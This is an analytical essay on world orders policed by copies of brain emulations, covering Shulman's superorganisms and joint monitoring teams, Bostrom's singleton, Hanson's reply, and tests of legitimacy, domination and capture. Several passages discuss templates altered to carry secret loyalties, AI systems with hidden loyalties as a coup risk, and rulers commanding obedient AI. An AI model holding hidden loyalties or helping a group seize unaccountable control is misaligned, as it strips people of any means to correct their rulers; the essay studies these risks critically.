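# Benign and Captured World Orders Enforced by Brain Emulations

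## How copies of a few minds could enforce one set of rules

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has yet built one of a human being, but economists, philosophers and futurists have written about the prospect for decades, in large part because whoever held the file could copy it, which no one can do with a human soldier or official. A government that trusted one person could run a million copies of that person, assign them to police work and inspection, and go back to the saved original whenever the copies began to change.

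In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that copies of this kind could enforce a single set of rules worldwide. Political philosophers have long asked when rulers have a right to power and how the people they rule can correct mistakes. A police force of copies makes both questions harder, because people have often removed bad governments only when officials stopped obeying orders, which copies might not do.

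### Emulations, templates and resets

With present methods, making an emulation would start with a dead brain. Technicians would preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into very thin sections, image each section finely enough to show the synapses (the junctions between neurons), and reconstruct the wiring from the images. Modellers would then add rules for how the neurons fire and how their connections change with use. Scanning destroys the brain, so a volunteer would give up biological life to be copied.

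Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation matches the original system's outputs, while an emulation also carries out the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail, so that it behaves as the original would and for the same reasons. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The difference matters for police work because officers meet situations that nobody rehearsed. An employer who picked a person for their judgement needs the copy to use the same judgement in those situations.

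Research is still far from producing such emulations. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026) presented a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. In humans, researchers have mapped about one cubic millimetre at the level of synapses. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) put a human emulation a few decades away. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, argued that very capable AI could shorten this to something like a year or more by removing every delay except slow laboratory work.

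A template is the saved state of one emulated person, from which an operator makes working copies. The copies start out identical but begin to diverge immediately because each has its own experiences. Drift is the gradual change in values that results. To reset a working copy, the operator deletes it and starts a new one from the template, which erases whatever the old copy had learned or come to care about. Emulation-based enforcement is policing, inspection and coercion carried out mainly by copies of chosen templates. These copies are called enforcers, and the people, states or groups who put them to work are called founders.

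### Bostrom's singleton

A world under one set of enforceable rules is called a singleton, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom took from set theory, where it means a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. At a minimum, the agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

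The definition of a singleton doesn't specify who makes decisions, or how. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and a "transcending upload", meaning an uploaded human mind that is enhanced to superintelligence and then achieves world domination. A singleton might not even have a headquarters. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, they would together count as an agency in Bostrom's broad sense. So would a moral code that required its followers to favour one another, once it had so many followers that there was no longer any advantage in holding out. A singleton could also contain any number of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does, and a superintelligent one might only maintain a few background conditions and go almost unnoticed in daily life.

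Whether an organization is a singleton depends on what it is able to do. An emulation world police that used its strength only to stop people from building plagues would still be a singleton if it could take control of taxes and territory and nobody could stop it.

Why would anyone want such a thing? Bostrom's answer is that some coordination problems may have no solution in a world with many independent powers at the top. He lists four that may matter particularly for humanity's future:

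- Arms races, which could end in enormous destruction or extinction and which are costly even when no war follows.
- A race to colonise space, in which the colonisers who spend everything on speed outrun those who spend anything on living well, until the race has burned up most of the resources within reach.
- Extreme inequality, where one state, group or individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or to take most of what there is.
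- Evolution in a bad direction, where competition favours kinds of beings or ways of life that nobody would have chosen. A singleton could change what competition rewards.

The item on inequality is odd because, as Bostrom grants, the winner of such a contest might itself form a singleton, which is also the proposed remedy. He argues that a singleton set up before anyone had the lead could have shared the benefits more evenly. That is plausible, but it depends heavily on who sets it up. Bostrom holds that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and warns that a bad one would ruin the whole civilisation. He also thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton.

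Among the technologies that might help it along he names better surveillance, reliable lie detection and mind control. Shulman added copying.

### From loyal copies to a police force

Shulman's argument begins with productivity at work. People are far more productive at their best than on average, because they get tired, bored and distracted. An employer of emulations could save a worker's state at its peak, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of under an hour or so. The gains from training would be larger and cumulative. An employer could train thousands or millions of copies of one person in different ways, test them all, build the next template from the best performers and delete the rest.

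This depends on emulations who are willing to be deleted. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves individually for shared aims. He offers several reasons to think some people would qualify. One is a view of personal identity, associated with the philosopher Derek Parfit, on which what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not the persistence of a particular body. Someone who holds this view may regard being deleted and restarted from last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Others might see deletion as death and accept it anyway, as a soldier accepts death for a country, because other copies will carry on their projects.

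Shulman also cites a 2009 survey of philosophers on a case in which a machine destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the person dies. This is weak evidence for superorganisms because the question concerned one person continuing as one copy. Shulman notes that it left out "copy-siblings", the relation that matters among enforcers. However, founders would need only a handful of unusual people, so they would not have to persuade a typical person.

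The same methods produce what Shulman calls trusted motivations. Every copy starts with its template's motives and loyalties. Testers could examine copies' psychology exhaustively, place them in staged situations, and observe the running software directly. What they learn about one copy's starting loyalties holds for all the template's other copies when they start, whereas a human police service has to vet every recruit separately. A copy that sees through a staged test cannot warn the next one if the tester deletes it first.

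Testing doesn't show what a copy will be like after a year on the job. Shulman proposes that members of the superorganism consent to deletion after a limited time, before their values have had time to change. The operator can then run any number of copies with the same stable motives, and these could act together even without any law governing them.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives two reasons to doubt that the copies would be so dependable. First, an emulation whose learning rules were slightly off would probably diverge from the original much as a person does under long exposure to a drug, staying recognisable but changing in mood and personality. Second, even a perfect emulation might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. Resets partly address the first problem, since a copy that lives for a day needs learning rules that are accurate only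 over a day. They help much less with the second, because if the person reacts badly to finding out that they are a copy with eight hours to live, every fresh copy will too.

Shulman thinks states that disliked all this would find it hard to abstain. If anyone can rent a computer and run another worker on it, wages fall until they barely cover the rent, and a lineage with a small productivity advantage can then price the others out of existence. A country could forbid the practice at home, but in an economy that might double every few weeks, a rival that allowed it could soon have overwhelming economic and military power.

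Shulman adds an example from war. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy the enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own population. This would be a catastrophe for a country of people who care about their own lives, but a superorganism could replace its losses on new hardware, and its members would regard the deaths as no worse than ordinary deletion. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would tend to predominate unless some form of global governance, a singleton in Bostrom's sense, controlled the competition.

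An operator could copy the saved states billions of times to staff an "ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force", replacing each copy after a short period of work. Shulman writes that a jurisdiction might have one such copy for each of its other residents.

That ratio assumes that emulations need very little hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need roughly 20,000 top-end AI chips, and that the world's stock at the end of 2026 could support about 2,000 emulations. A watcher for each of some eight billion people would take about four million times that stock. If the residents are themselves emulations, as Shulman expects most eventually to be, a watcher needs about as much hardware as the person watched, so full surveillance would only double the hardware required. Emulations that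 need less hardware may also be possible, though the memo argues that simplified versions would probably not stay faithful to the original over months or years. On its figures, an early force would be more likely to inspect a few dangerous sites than to watch everyone. The memo also predicts that AI will do almost any mental work at far lower cost, so the case for emulated police has to rest on wanting a specific person's values and judgement, and the memo questions that case too.

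Shulman writes that the full-sized force could prohibit weapons of mass destruction, regulate emulations' reproduction and experiments on them, and enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He does not suggest that the technology favours either outcome, and it is hard to see why it would. Resets that keep a police chief from slowly corrupting the officers who protect a constitution also keep a tyrant's officers from slowly developing moral objections. Shulman has since returned to the problem in the context of artificial intelligence, discussing with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours how hard it may be to prevent coups once AI is central to the military and the police.

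### Joint teams for parties that distrust each other

A police force copied from one saved state answers to whoever controls that saved state. Shulman also describes an arrangement for parties who would never accept one another's police. He imagines two countries that distrust each other, each governed by copies from its own lineage. Both would gain from a treaty restricting some dangerous technology. The treaty would fail without inspection and enforcement, but an inspector who sees enough to verify compliance may also see enough to plan an attack.

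Shulman proposes a monitoring team with copies from every lineage in the ruling coalition, so that no party has to trust another's report. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects the emulations from tampering, since the owner of an ordinary computer could alter the minds running on it. Because the code is open, every party can at least read what the program does. All the members inspect the team's sensory feeds together, which makes it harder to show one of them a doctored scene.

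The team's messages to the outside must be short, which leaves no room for hidden codes, and public, so that no party receives a private report. Each member can independently alert the wider world to a violation, so a majority on the team cannot silence a member who objects. The operators also regularly return the whole team to its saved states, which erases everything it saw inside a country. A state can therefore let the monitors in anywhere without much fear that what they learn will help an enemy, except as punishment for breaking the treaty.

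The scheme is clever because the monitors may see everything but can report little beyond a verdict. Shulman argues that extending the protocol from two lineages to many would create a global singleton without conquest. The proposal remains a sketch. He does not say who would write the host program or how outsiders should judge an alarm that one member raises and the others deny, and he does not test the design against an adversary.

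The scheme also has safeguards only for the lineages in the ruling coalition, which it stops from cheating one another. The monitors would "observe and test every member of the global citizenry", but most citizens would have no copy on the monitoring team to raise an alarm for them, so two dictatorships could sign and keep such a treaty without protecting their citizens.

Shulman's reason for such extreme measures is the competition described above. He argues that under enough pressure, emulations would have to alter their own software in ways that raised output but risked insanity or changed values, because rivals who did so would win. After enough rounds of this, the population might be one that earlier humans and emulations would consider worthless. He therefore finds it plausible that emulations who could form a singleton would try to do so before dispersal through space made it impossible.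 Their values might already be quite inhuman by then, so he recommends shaping the first emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation. He acknowledges that superorganisms make a singleton with objectionable values more likely, while reducing the risk of ruin through unrestrained competition.

### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, who had been writing about the economics of emulation since the 1990s, responded in October 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He found two arguments in the paper and rejected both. The first is a general argument that coordination brings huge gains, shared values make coordination easier, and sharing values has few drawbacks, so evolution should favour ever larger groups with the same values. The second is that emulations make the drawbacks especially small and the gains especially large.

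Hanson suspects that the general argument depends on picturing values as a small file, which a large mind can store in all its parts as easily as in one. He sees no reason to assume that values separate so neatly from the rest of a mind. When parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change along with everything else, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. He thinks history supports this, since successful species and organisations often enforce strong loyalty on a small scale, in a team or a firm, but much less across a nation. Even agents with exactly the same values can coordinate badly. And if more value-sharing were worth the effort, that would be a reason to expect somewhat larger groups, not one group the size of the world.

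Hanson objects that using brief copies of a single template sacrifices adaptation. Copies assigned to different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A template chosen for its average performance may also be much worse at each task than the best specialist. Evolution and culture have already shaped human minds for loyal teams over a long time, so selecting further for loyalty would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

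In the last part of his reply, Hanson says he thinks property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of Shulman's gains at low cost. An emulation could agree before its creation to start life with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay its way. He points out that farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not yield enough. Emulations would already need property rights to protect them from theft or enslavement by copies of other people, and once those rights existed, it would cost little to apply them among copies of the same person. Hanson concedes that if all the workers for some range of tasks are copies of one intensely trained emulation, they will find it a bit easier to coordinate.

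The point about adaptation applies to a world police. Smugglers learn from each encounter with an inspector, but an inspector who is reset to the same template every evening loses whatever he learned that day. The founders would have to update the template from time to time, and whoever did so would decide what every enforcer knows and believes. The historical pattern is weaker evidence, since none of the organisations in it could copy a trusted member or restore one to an earlier state.

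Relying on property and contract means relying on someone to enforce them. Shulman had already said that emulations might be hard to regulate without emulated police, possibly drawn from superorganisms because their values would be stable. If many separate states do the enforcing, the arms races on Bostrom's list continue among those states, and contract law within each state does not stop them. Hanson quotes Shulman's example of the surprise attack but does not discuss the treaty design meant to deal with such rivalries.

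Hanson's argument is strongest against the claim that competition alone would produce a singleton. It is weaker against the possibility that a coalition would set one up on purpose and pay for it, as states pay for armies that earn nothing. Hanson takes no position in his reply on whether people living under a world police built from a few templates would have any reason to accept it.

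## What "benign" and "captured" mean

People living under a world police might accept it because it keeps them safe, because they believe in it, because it follows fair rules, or because they have enough power over it that nobody can turn it against them. Each reason gives a different test of whether a singleton is benign. A singleton passes the test of results if people live better under it than they otherwise would. It passes the test of acceptance if the people it governs believe it has a right to rule. It passes the test of fair procedure if officials make and apply decisions fairly, for example through honest elections and courts that treat like cases alike. It passes the test of freedom from domination if people are not subject to a power that could interfere with them at will, whether or not it does.

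The four tests give similar results for most real governments. Their results differ in unusual cases, and a police force of copies would make some of these much easier to bring about.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. The acceptance test measures only the belief. An institution has the right to rule only if its officials are morally justified in making rules and penalizing disobedience, and the people under the rules have reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, that don't depend on whether they like each rule. Having agreed to follow a club's rules is one such reason.

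The paper, by a philosopher and a political scientist, is about institutions such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council. It sets a lower standard for legitimacy than for justice because people disagree about what justice requires, and if everyone withheld support until an institution was fully just by their own standards, there would be no effective institutions to make the world more just. Under this lower standard, an extremely unjust institution is still illegitimate.

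Buchanan and Keohane reject three simpler standards for legitimacy. The first is the consent of states. If it were enough, tyrannies could grant a right to rule that they lack themselves, and if every state's consent were necessary, each tyranny would have a veto. By this argument, a treaty between two dictatorships would not be enough to make one of Shulman's joint monitoring teams legitimate, however well the team worked. The second standard, the consent of democratic states, matters more, and they presume that an institution without it is illegitimate. But a weak democracy may have no real choice about joining, and democracies tend to neglect foreigners. The third is full global democracy, which they think is out of reach for now because there is no worldwide public used to deciding things together.

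Their own standard has three substantive criteria:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, subsistence, and freedom from slavery and forced occupations. If emulations count as persons, a police force of unwilling copies fails here at once.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide something people could not otherwise get. Its legitimacy comes into question if a feasible and morally acceptable alternative would do significantly better without excessive costs of transition.
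- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct must not depart grossly from its own declared procedures and goals.

An institution's claim to rule is stronger the more of these criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution may be legitimate while failing one or two of them, if the alternative is grim enough and the institution is able and willing to correct itself. Founders of an emulation police would invoke this exception, since they would be offering protection from catastrophe.

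Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets the criteria, because insiders hold the information. Buchanan and Keohane therefore add requirements about access to information. They argue that accountability needs standards, information about performance, and a way for those holding officials to account to penalise them. An institution can have all three and still be accountable to the wrong people. The World Bank, for example, has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors. So people must also be able to dispute who holds officials to account and for what, and independent groups outside the institution must be able to obtain information, check it and pass it on. If officials persistently withhold what outsiders would need, Buchanan and Keohane presume the institution illegitimate, much as a buyer should suspect a used car that the seller will not let a mechanic examine.

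This standard works well for the WTO but is too weak for a world police. It was designed for bodies that do not try to monopolise violence, so it borrows less from theories of the state. An emulation police would have more coercive power than any state has had. Comparative benefit would also be hard to judge under a singleton, because there would be no rival order for comparison. The three criteria are therefore best treated as a minimum.

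### Domination

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, has been central to reviving the idea that freedom means the absence of domination. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) traces the idea to Rome, where a slave was someone who depended on a master's will, however much the master let them do. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit said that being free, for the Romans, meant having no boss.

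The definition builds on the idea of interference. Another agent interferes with your choice by removing an option, replacing it (for instance, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it to you, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates you in a choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets the worker speak at election time. The worker speaks with permission that the employer could withdraw.

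Pettit calls such power arbitrary, meaning unchecked, whether or not the employer would use it wisely. He considers domination clearly objectionable only when it affects the basic liberties, the choices that people in a given society need in order to flourish, such as speaking, associating and moving house. Even then, people need only enough protection to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

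A state that protects people from one another has to interfere with them constantly, so it could become their master itself. Pettit describes three powers that would make it one: the power to hold people inside its borders, to single out individuals for hostile treatment, or to impose general laws regardless of what citizens think. His remedies are a guaranteed right to leave, the rule of law backed by separate and mutually checking branches of government, and popular control through elections and public challenge. The right to leave means little when one order covers the whole world. Pettit also proposes a "tough-luck test". Someone who ends up with a prison near their house should have good reason to think the decision was bad luck, meaning that the system, working properly, would have produced it without any ill will towards them.

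*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) argues that nobody could be free on Pettit's account. Simpson imagines a slave with three kind masters. No master is strong enough to interfere alone, but any two together are. The slave does as he likes, but only with their joint permission, so by Pettit's reasoning he is unfree. Citizens strong enough to resist a government could likewise combine against any single citizen, so each citizen is in the slave's position. Simpson concludes that freedom must rest partly on other people's virtue, which Pettit's theory does not allow.

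Pettit replies that a people is a team with a few ready-made plans, such as voting, protesting and suing, and that none of these is a plan for attacking an individual. Drivers together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but that gives them no joint plan for running down cyclists. The reply seems fair for ordinary citizens in ordinary times, though mobs have sometimes attacked people without a ready-made plan. It does not settle the worry about enforcers. Copies of one template share their motives from the start, work under a common command, and are trained in the kind of interference that Simpson's three masters would have to organise, so they are much more like those masters than like a crowd of drivers. If enforcers can act together against anyone, then on Pettit's view someone outside their ranks must be able to stop them, and even on Simpson's view it would be rash to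 rely on the virtue of a single person copied a million times.

### What counts as capture

A singleton is captured if part of its population decides how its power is used and the rest cannot remove or overrule them. This holds whatever is written in its charter, the basic law that sets out what the enforcers may do and who may change their instructions. Those in control could be one person, a coalition of founders, a lineage of copies, or a permanent majority of voters, and they may use the power generously. Capture comes in degrees, because the rest may be able to remove or overrule them, but only by suffering terrible losses.

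If inspectors misread a sensor and raid a hospital, they have made a terrible mistake, but the order is not captured so long as the victims can complain and somebody with authority over the inspectors has to act on the complaint.

Corruption is officials breaking the rules for private gain. Under the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in the 1990s, Iraq could sell oil to pay for food while under sanctions. Buchanan and Keohane report that Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods from 3,614 companies, and that more than half of the companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle. At least one senior UN official profited. Buchanan and Keohane consider the most damning charge to be that neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office followed the UN's own accountability procedures. Corruption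 becomes capture when the people taking the money also control every office that could stop them. That did not happen here, since an independent committee was able to investigate and publish the figures.

Ordinary partisanship is also different. A party that wins an election and gives its own regions the best inspection contracts is using public power to benefit part of the population. The losers may be right to resent it, but they can still win the next election and take the contracts back.

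Zupan's *Inside Job* draws attention to capture by government insiders who pursue their own agendas, whereas people often picture capture by outside interests, such as an industry that controls its regulator. Capture by insiders is more likely in a world police, since no outside interest would have comparable force. The insiders need not be police officers, since a few engineers who maintain the templates could be enough. A captured organization can still be quite accountable, but to the wrong people, as the World Bank's record with its donors suggests.

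### Four cases

Each of the four orders in the table below has something badly wrong with it, although people dispute this about the kind ruler. So if an order passes a test, that test has failed to detect what is wrong with it.

| Case | Good results | Acceptance | Fair procedure | Freedom from domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kind ruler whom nobody can remove | Passes | Passes | May pass | Fails |
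| An elected order that is cruel to a minority | May pass | Passes with the majority | May pass | Fails |
| A secret takeover, with conduct unchanged so far | Passes | Passes | Seems to pass | Fails |
| An order everyone endorses because its enforcers shaped opinion | May pass | Passes | May pass | Fails |

Suppose a kind ruler controls the templates, has ended famine and war, and publishes the laws and obeys them. The ruler may even have won a fair election, after which no more were held. People say their lives are good. But the enforcers take orders from the ruler alone, so every liberty lasts only as long as the ruler's goodwill. This order could satisfy all three of Buchanan and Keohane's substantive criteria, but it would fail their further requirement that people be able to challenge the terms on which officials answer to them.

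The cruel majority may win every election honestly. If the minority is small, average welfare may be high, and a results test that adds up everyone's welfare will not detect the cruelty. Assessing each person's life separately would reveal it, as would applying the standard of minimal moral acceptability. Buchanan and Keohane hold that persecuting a minority democratically does not make a majority immune from sanctions or intervention. But under a singleton, no outside power is left to impose sanctions or intervene.

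Applying the domination test to each person, instead of to "the people" as a whole, also reveals the fault. Members of the minority have no reason to attribute the cruelty to bad luck. If alliances shift and next year's government may need the minority's votes, the order is unjust but not captured, because it is still open to change from below. If the majority is a fixed bloc that controls the enforcers and can ignore the courts, it has captured the order through elections.

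A technician could alter a template so that every new copy obeys a small group first and the charter second. While the group waits to act, inspections, trials and elections would go on as before, and anyone who judged the order by its conduct would find nothing wrong. The report *AI-enabled coups* lists AI systems with hard-to-detect secret loyalties among the risk factors for a coup. Emulations pose a similar danger because an operator can start a whole workforce from one altered file.

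In Pettit's theory such people have already lost their freedom. Someone who learns only afterwards that another person had power over their basic liberties was unfree the whole time, although they never felt it. But Pettit also requires that the dominating party know of its power. So if a template were accidentally more loyal to one founder than to the charter, there would be no domination until the founder found out. People would already have lost control of their police by then, which is a reason not to define a benign order by the absence of domination alone.

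Shaped opinion is the hardest case. Suppose enforcers with access to everyone's messages spend a generation steering what people read, until the whole population sincerely supports them. The people could vote the enforcers out, and the enforcers might even obey, but nobody wants them gone. The acceptance test fails here because the enforcers produced the acceptance, and an honest vote count fails for the same reason. Pettit's account helps because it counts deception and the manipulation of someone's understanding as interference. By that standard, the enforcers are already interfering, not merely able to interfere.

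Every state shapes opinion somewhat, if only by running schools, and no clear line separates this from manipulation. Buchanan and Keohane's emphasis on independent sources of information suggests a workable check. The check is whether people could learn how the enforcers had influenced them from someone the enforcers don't employ and can't punish, and whether they would still support the order once they knew. Without such a source, even unanimous support is poor evidence that the order is benign.

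### Justified and correctable

These cases favour defining a benign singleton as one whose power is justified to the people under it and which those people can correct.

An order is "justified" if those who run it can publicly give each person subject to it, including members of unpopular minorities, reasons that the person could accept without being deceived. Not everyone has to actually agree, since somebody who wants to build a plague never will. An order is "correctable" if people can find out what the enforcers do, overturn decisions and remove whoever commands them, and if the enforcers comply. Buchanan and Keohane assume that someone can impose a sanction after the accountable officials have failed. In an order with a world police, the police may be the only body strong enough to impose that sanction, and people could not correct the order by voting if the police ignored the vote.

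Freedom from domination is not enough on its own, even though it gave the right answer in every row of the table. Besides the problem of the unwitting founder, a population could have firm control of a police force it had no good reason to create. An intrusive inspection service that prevented no catastrophe would waste resources and privacy even if every inspector answered to the voters. Correctability alone falls short for a similar reason, because a majority may be able to correct its treatment of a minority and decline to. Justification alone is also not enough, because a justification that is sound when the founders write it can fail later, as threats fade or as people learn that the founders were wrong about something, and by then the order needs a way to change.

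Some singletons would be neither benign nor captured. For example, enforcers might faithfully carry out a charter that nobody, not even the founders, can amend. If the charter contained a bad rule, everyone would suffer from it and nobody could correct it. No group would be in charge, and the order would not serve any part of its population.

### In defence of the kind ruler

Some people defend rule by a kind ruler, usually imagined as one person or a few commanding an obedient and extremely capable AI. They start from the claim that most people wish others more good than harm. They argue that history makes absolute power look worse than it need be, because earlier rulers never held it securely. Those rulers feared being overthrown and killed, so they crushed rivals. They needed their subjects' labour and land, so they took it. They were also badly informed. In 1959 the party chief of Ryazan,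 a Soviet region, promised Khrushchev that he would triple its meat deliveries, and slaughtered so many animals to keep the promise that production collapsed afterwards. On this view, much of the suffering under dictatorships came from fear, greed and ignorance, and less of it from deliberate cruelty.

The defenders argue that a ruler with no rivals, immense wealth and an honest adviser would have much less reason to do harm. Making everyone prosperous would cost the ruler almost nothing. Over decades or centuries, the ruler could listen to critics without fearing them and might become a better person than when they took power. The defenders also compare this with the alternative they expect, in which many rivals can each build terrible weapons and the most ruthless has the advantage. They admit that a sadist might win absolute power, with horrible results.

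Only part of this argument carries over to emulations. Loyal enforcers would give a ruler security but not honest advice. The ruler could choose flatterers as templates, and a reset would erase any doubts an adviser had formed over years of watching the ruler make mistakes.

Leopold II was a constitutional monarch in Belgium and, during the same years, the absolute ruler of the Congo, where his regime killed and mutilated people for rubber. How he ruled depended on the limits on his power, not only on his character. A defender can answer that Leopold wanted money, which a secure world ruler would not need. That is fair, but a ruler who needs nothing from people also has less reason to pay attention to them. Comfort may not lead to moral growth either. Many comfortable people never reconsider their views, and a ruler who wanted to be admired could arrange it without changing.

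The republican answer, as Simpson sets out Pettit's position, is that freedom requires independence of other people's will, "even the goodwill of others", and that only an external check can secure it. A ruler's own moral convictions don't count as a check, since the ruler could abandon them. This answer doesn't depend on predicting the ruler's character, because without an external check, subjects are unfree even under a kind ruler who has spent a thousand years on self-improvement.

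Niko Kolodny, whose book *The Pecking Order* (2023) Pettit is answering, would not go so far. He thinks the underlying wrong is subordination, a relation in which one person ranks below another. As Pettit reads Kolodny, the stronger party can end the subordination by refusing to use or endorse an advantage, without giving up the power. Pettit takes this as a reason to prefer his own view, and uses Ibsen's *A Doll's House* as an example. If subordination were the whole problem, Nora's would disappear once her husband Torvald had enough goodwill, even though the law would still give him power over her. Similarly, a kind world ruler could escape Kolodny's objection by taking the right attitude. But Kolodny also sets conditions for officials, such as answering to citizens for how they use their power, and a ruler whom nobody can remove answers to people only when he chooses to.

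Someone who cares only about how well lives go may find the republican answer irrelevant if people are safe, rich and unafraid, but there is still a practical reason to doubt the defence of the kind ruler. It relies on a forecast about the psychology of someone in a position that nobody has ever held. Such forecasts are often wrong, and the people who would suffer from a mistake in this one could do nothing about it. The defenders' best argument is the comparison with armed rivals. If armed rivalry were the only alternative, a secure ruler might be the lesser evil, but that would not make the ruler's order benign. The comparison also leaves out a world police that its own population could control.

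### Why a captured world might stay captured

States go bad fairly often, and Bostrom lists several ways in which other states help limit the damage. A state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors. Other states may invade it or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Science and technology filter in from elsewhere, and more successful societies serve as models for reformers and revolutionaries. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, because there would be nobody outside it.

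Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies and regions within it. This could help a great deal against stagnation and honest error, since people in one region could see that another had found a better way to run its courts, for example. It would help less against capture, because the regions would exist only with the singleton's permission, and a group that had taken over the enforcers could withdraw that permission.

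The economist Bryan Caplan reached a similar worry by asking whether totalitarian regimes have been short-lived by nature or by luck. In extracts on Econlib (2005) from a chapter called "The Totalitarian Threat", he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, that Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume relatively normal lives after Mao, and that Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years before it was defeated in war.

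Caplan's answer is based on the problem of succession. A regime lasts only if each new generation of leaders believes in it as firmly as the last. While freer and richer countries exist, a totalitarian state must let its rising officials learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those officials see abroad weakens their belief. A world government would remove the foreign examples. Caplan therefore considers the main dangers to be political movement towards world government and any technology that helps solve the succession problem.

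He was thinking of human dictators, but emulation would solve the succession problem about as well as anything could. A ruler who became an emulation would not die of old age. Successors could be copies of a template saved when the founding generation's conviction was strongest, and the enforcers would never retire. Hanson's objection that identical copies adapt badly is also somewhat weaker when there is no rival to fall behind. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes a related possibility for simulated beings in general, in which rulers might reset an entire simulation to a point before they began to lose control.

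Revolution is the other traditional remedy. The economist Ludwig von Mises believed that the threat of revolution forces dictators to adopt the policies voters would have chosen. Caplan (2008), in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, argues that Mises overrated the threat. If a captured emulation police reliably obeyed, the threat would not be credible, and their disagreement would matter little.

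A captured singleton would not necessarily last for ever. Members of the ruling group could quarrel, or the ruler could have a change of heart. Bostrom notes that strong cryptography might make centralised control harder to establish. Caplan puts the risk of perpetual totalitarianism at 5 per cent over the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower, since most long-lasting tyrannies would still end at some point. A newer version of its profile says that a regime seeking stability would first have to dominate much of the world, and then eliminate external competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. A singleton has no external competitors by definition, and loyal enforcers would make resistance much easier to suppress. Stopping social change among billions of people looks much harder. But capture does not have to be perpetual to count as lock-in,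 a state in which some important feature of the future has become very unlikely to change, and even a few centuries without any means of correction would be very bad.

Caplan also suggests how a world might get into this position. He sees fascism and communism as movements built on the belief that only great sacrifice could avert a grave danger to the world. In a later Econlib post (2008), he describes a future in which exaggerated fears of doomsday are used to justify a world government that turns totalitarian, though he says he has never lost sleep over it. An emulation police force founded to stop engineered plagues would fit this description closely, except that the fear might be well founded. 80,000 Hours expects some increase in global cooperation to be worth the risk, but is unsure how to weigh the danger of catastrophe against that of tyranny.

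## Whether an order founded by a few can become legitimate

The people under a world police could control it only through courts, elected bodies and inspectors with authority over it. None of these would exist worldwide when somebody first ran a reliable brain emulation. Whoever held the first templates would have to decide almost at once whether to copy them, for what work, and who else could have them. Waiting could let a rival catch up, perhaps within months. The founders would therefore act before any institution could authorise them to act for everyone. If they later set up an institution to approve what they had done, its authority would come from them.

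Lawyers discuss a version of this problem in terms of constituent power, the power to make a constitution, as distinct from the powers that a constitution grants. Loughlin (2017), in *On Constituent Power*, takes the classic statement of the idea from the Abbé Sieyès, a theorist of the French Revolution who held that this power belongs to the nation. In his view, a government has only the powers that the nation delegates to it, and no delegate may change the terms of the delegation. But a nation cannot act until somebody organises it. Rousseau had already noticed that strangers could agree on a constitution for the common good only if they were already the people that the constitution was supposed to make them. The legal philosopher Hans Lindahl points out that someone has to seize the initiative and decide who belongs to the group and what interests its members share.

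The legal theorist Hans Kelsen argued that every law gets its validity from a higher law. No law stands above the first constitution, so on his view lawyers presuppose its validity and leave the question of who authorised it to politics. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, thought a constitution rests on the decision of a sovereign will. Loughlin thinks no single act settles the matter, because constituent power lies in a continuing relation between the people and those who govern in their name. On his account, the question of who speaks for the people has to stay open.

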